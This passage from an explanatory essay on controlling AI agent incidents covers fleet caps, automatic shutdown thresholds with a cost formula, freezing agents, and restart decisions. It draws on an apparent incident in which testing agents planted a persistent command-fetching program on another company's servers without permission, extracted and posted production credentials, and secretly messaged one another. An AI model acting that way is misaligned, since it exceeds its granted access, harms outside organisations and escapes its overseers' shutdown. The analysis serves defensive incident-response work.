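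Population caps limit how far a problem can spread before someone notices. If every agent launches another every ten minutes, one agent becomes more than 1,000 in 100 minutes, while a cap of 20 stops the growth in under an hour. A cap on agents launched by other agents wouldn't have prevented this incident, since OpenAI itself chose to run tens of thousands. But a smaller fleet is easier to investigate. If an engineer needs ten minutes to check each agent, 20 agents take a little over three hours and 1,200 take 200 hours.

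None of these measures can stop code running on another organisation's computers. The agents had installed a program on Hugging Face's servers that fetched new commands every five seconds. Shutting down every agent at OpenAI would have left it running. Reid and colleagues distinguish systems in which one organisation governs every agent from systems that extend into other organisations, where the first organisation's controls no longer cover everything. OpenAI's agents had extended into Hugging Face's systems without permission, so a complete shutdown needed Hugging Face's help. With an agreed emergency contact, the companies might have discovered the connection before July 20.

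### Automatic shutdown or a human decision

Agents extracted the first production credentials from Hugging Face at 04:38 on July 11 and posted them on the board 26 minutes later, at 05:04. A person who took the full 30 minutes to judge an alert raised at 04:38 would have been too late to stop the credentials from spreading, whereas a program can stop agents within seconds.

The drawback is that automatic shutdown also acts on false alarms. How much this matters depends on the cost of stopping. Let p be the probability that an alarm is real, C the cost of a needless stop and L the loss that stopping prevents when the alarm is real. Stopping is worthwhile if

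pL > (1 − p)C, or p > C ÷ (C + L).

Suppose a real breakout would cost $1 million. If pausing a test wastes $2,000 of computing time, the operator should stop the test whenever the alarm has more than about a 0.2% chance of being real. If the agents run a payment system and stopping them costs $200,000, the threshold rises to about 17%. An automatic stop therefore suits a hacking test well, since no customer is waiting for the result.

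Some jobs, such as changing a customer database, can't safely stop midway. Engineers should define safe stopping points for them in advance, or have the program finish the current step and refuse the next one. A compromised agent could exploit this delay, so the step needs to be short, and the program, not the agent, should decide when it is complete.

Freezing an agent, like withdrawing its credentials, is easy to reverse after a false alarm. It also keeps the agent's memory and files as evidence for investigators. But freezing doesn't undo what the agent has already done, so responders at OpenAI still had to remove 22 administrator accounts and shut 311 message areas.

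Few companies seem to have practised any of this. *Human in the loop is not yet an AI agent recovery plan* (Faye, 2026) reports on a theCUBE Research survey of 25 technology and security leaders, published in October 2026. None of the 19 who had agents in regular use let them take high-risk actions without human involvement. But only four of the 25 had tested their response to an AI incident, and 11 admitted gaps in their ability to reconstruct what agents had done. The sample is small, but a company can clearly require approval for risky actions and still not be ready to take over when an agent acts without asking.

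People are more useful for deciding when to restart. OpenAI's most damaging decision was arguably to resume the tests on July 7, after it had repaired the server but before it understood what the agents had been doing. A program could have checked that the known flaw had been fixed, but a person was needed to ask why agents that were supposed to be working alone had been messaging one another, and to keep the tests paused until that question was answered.
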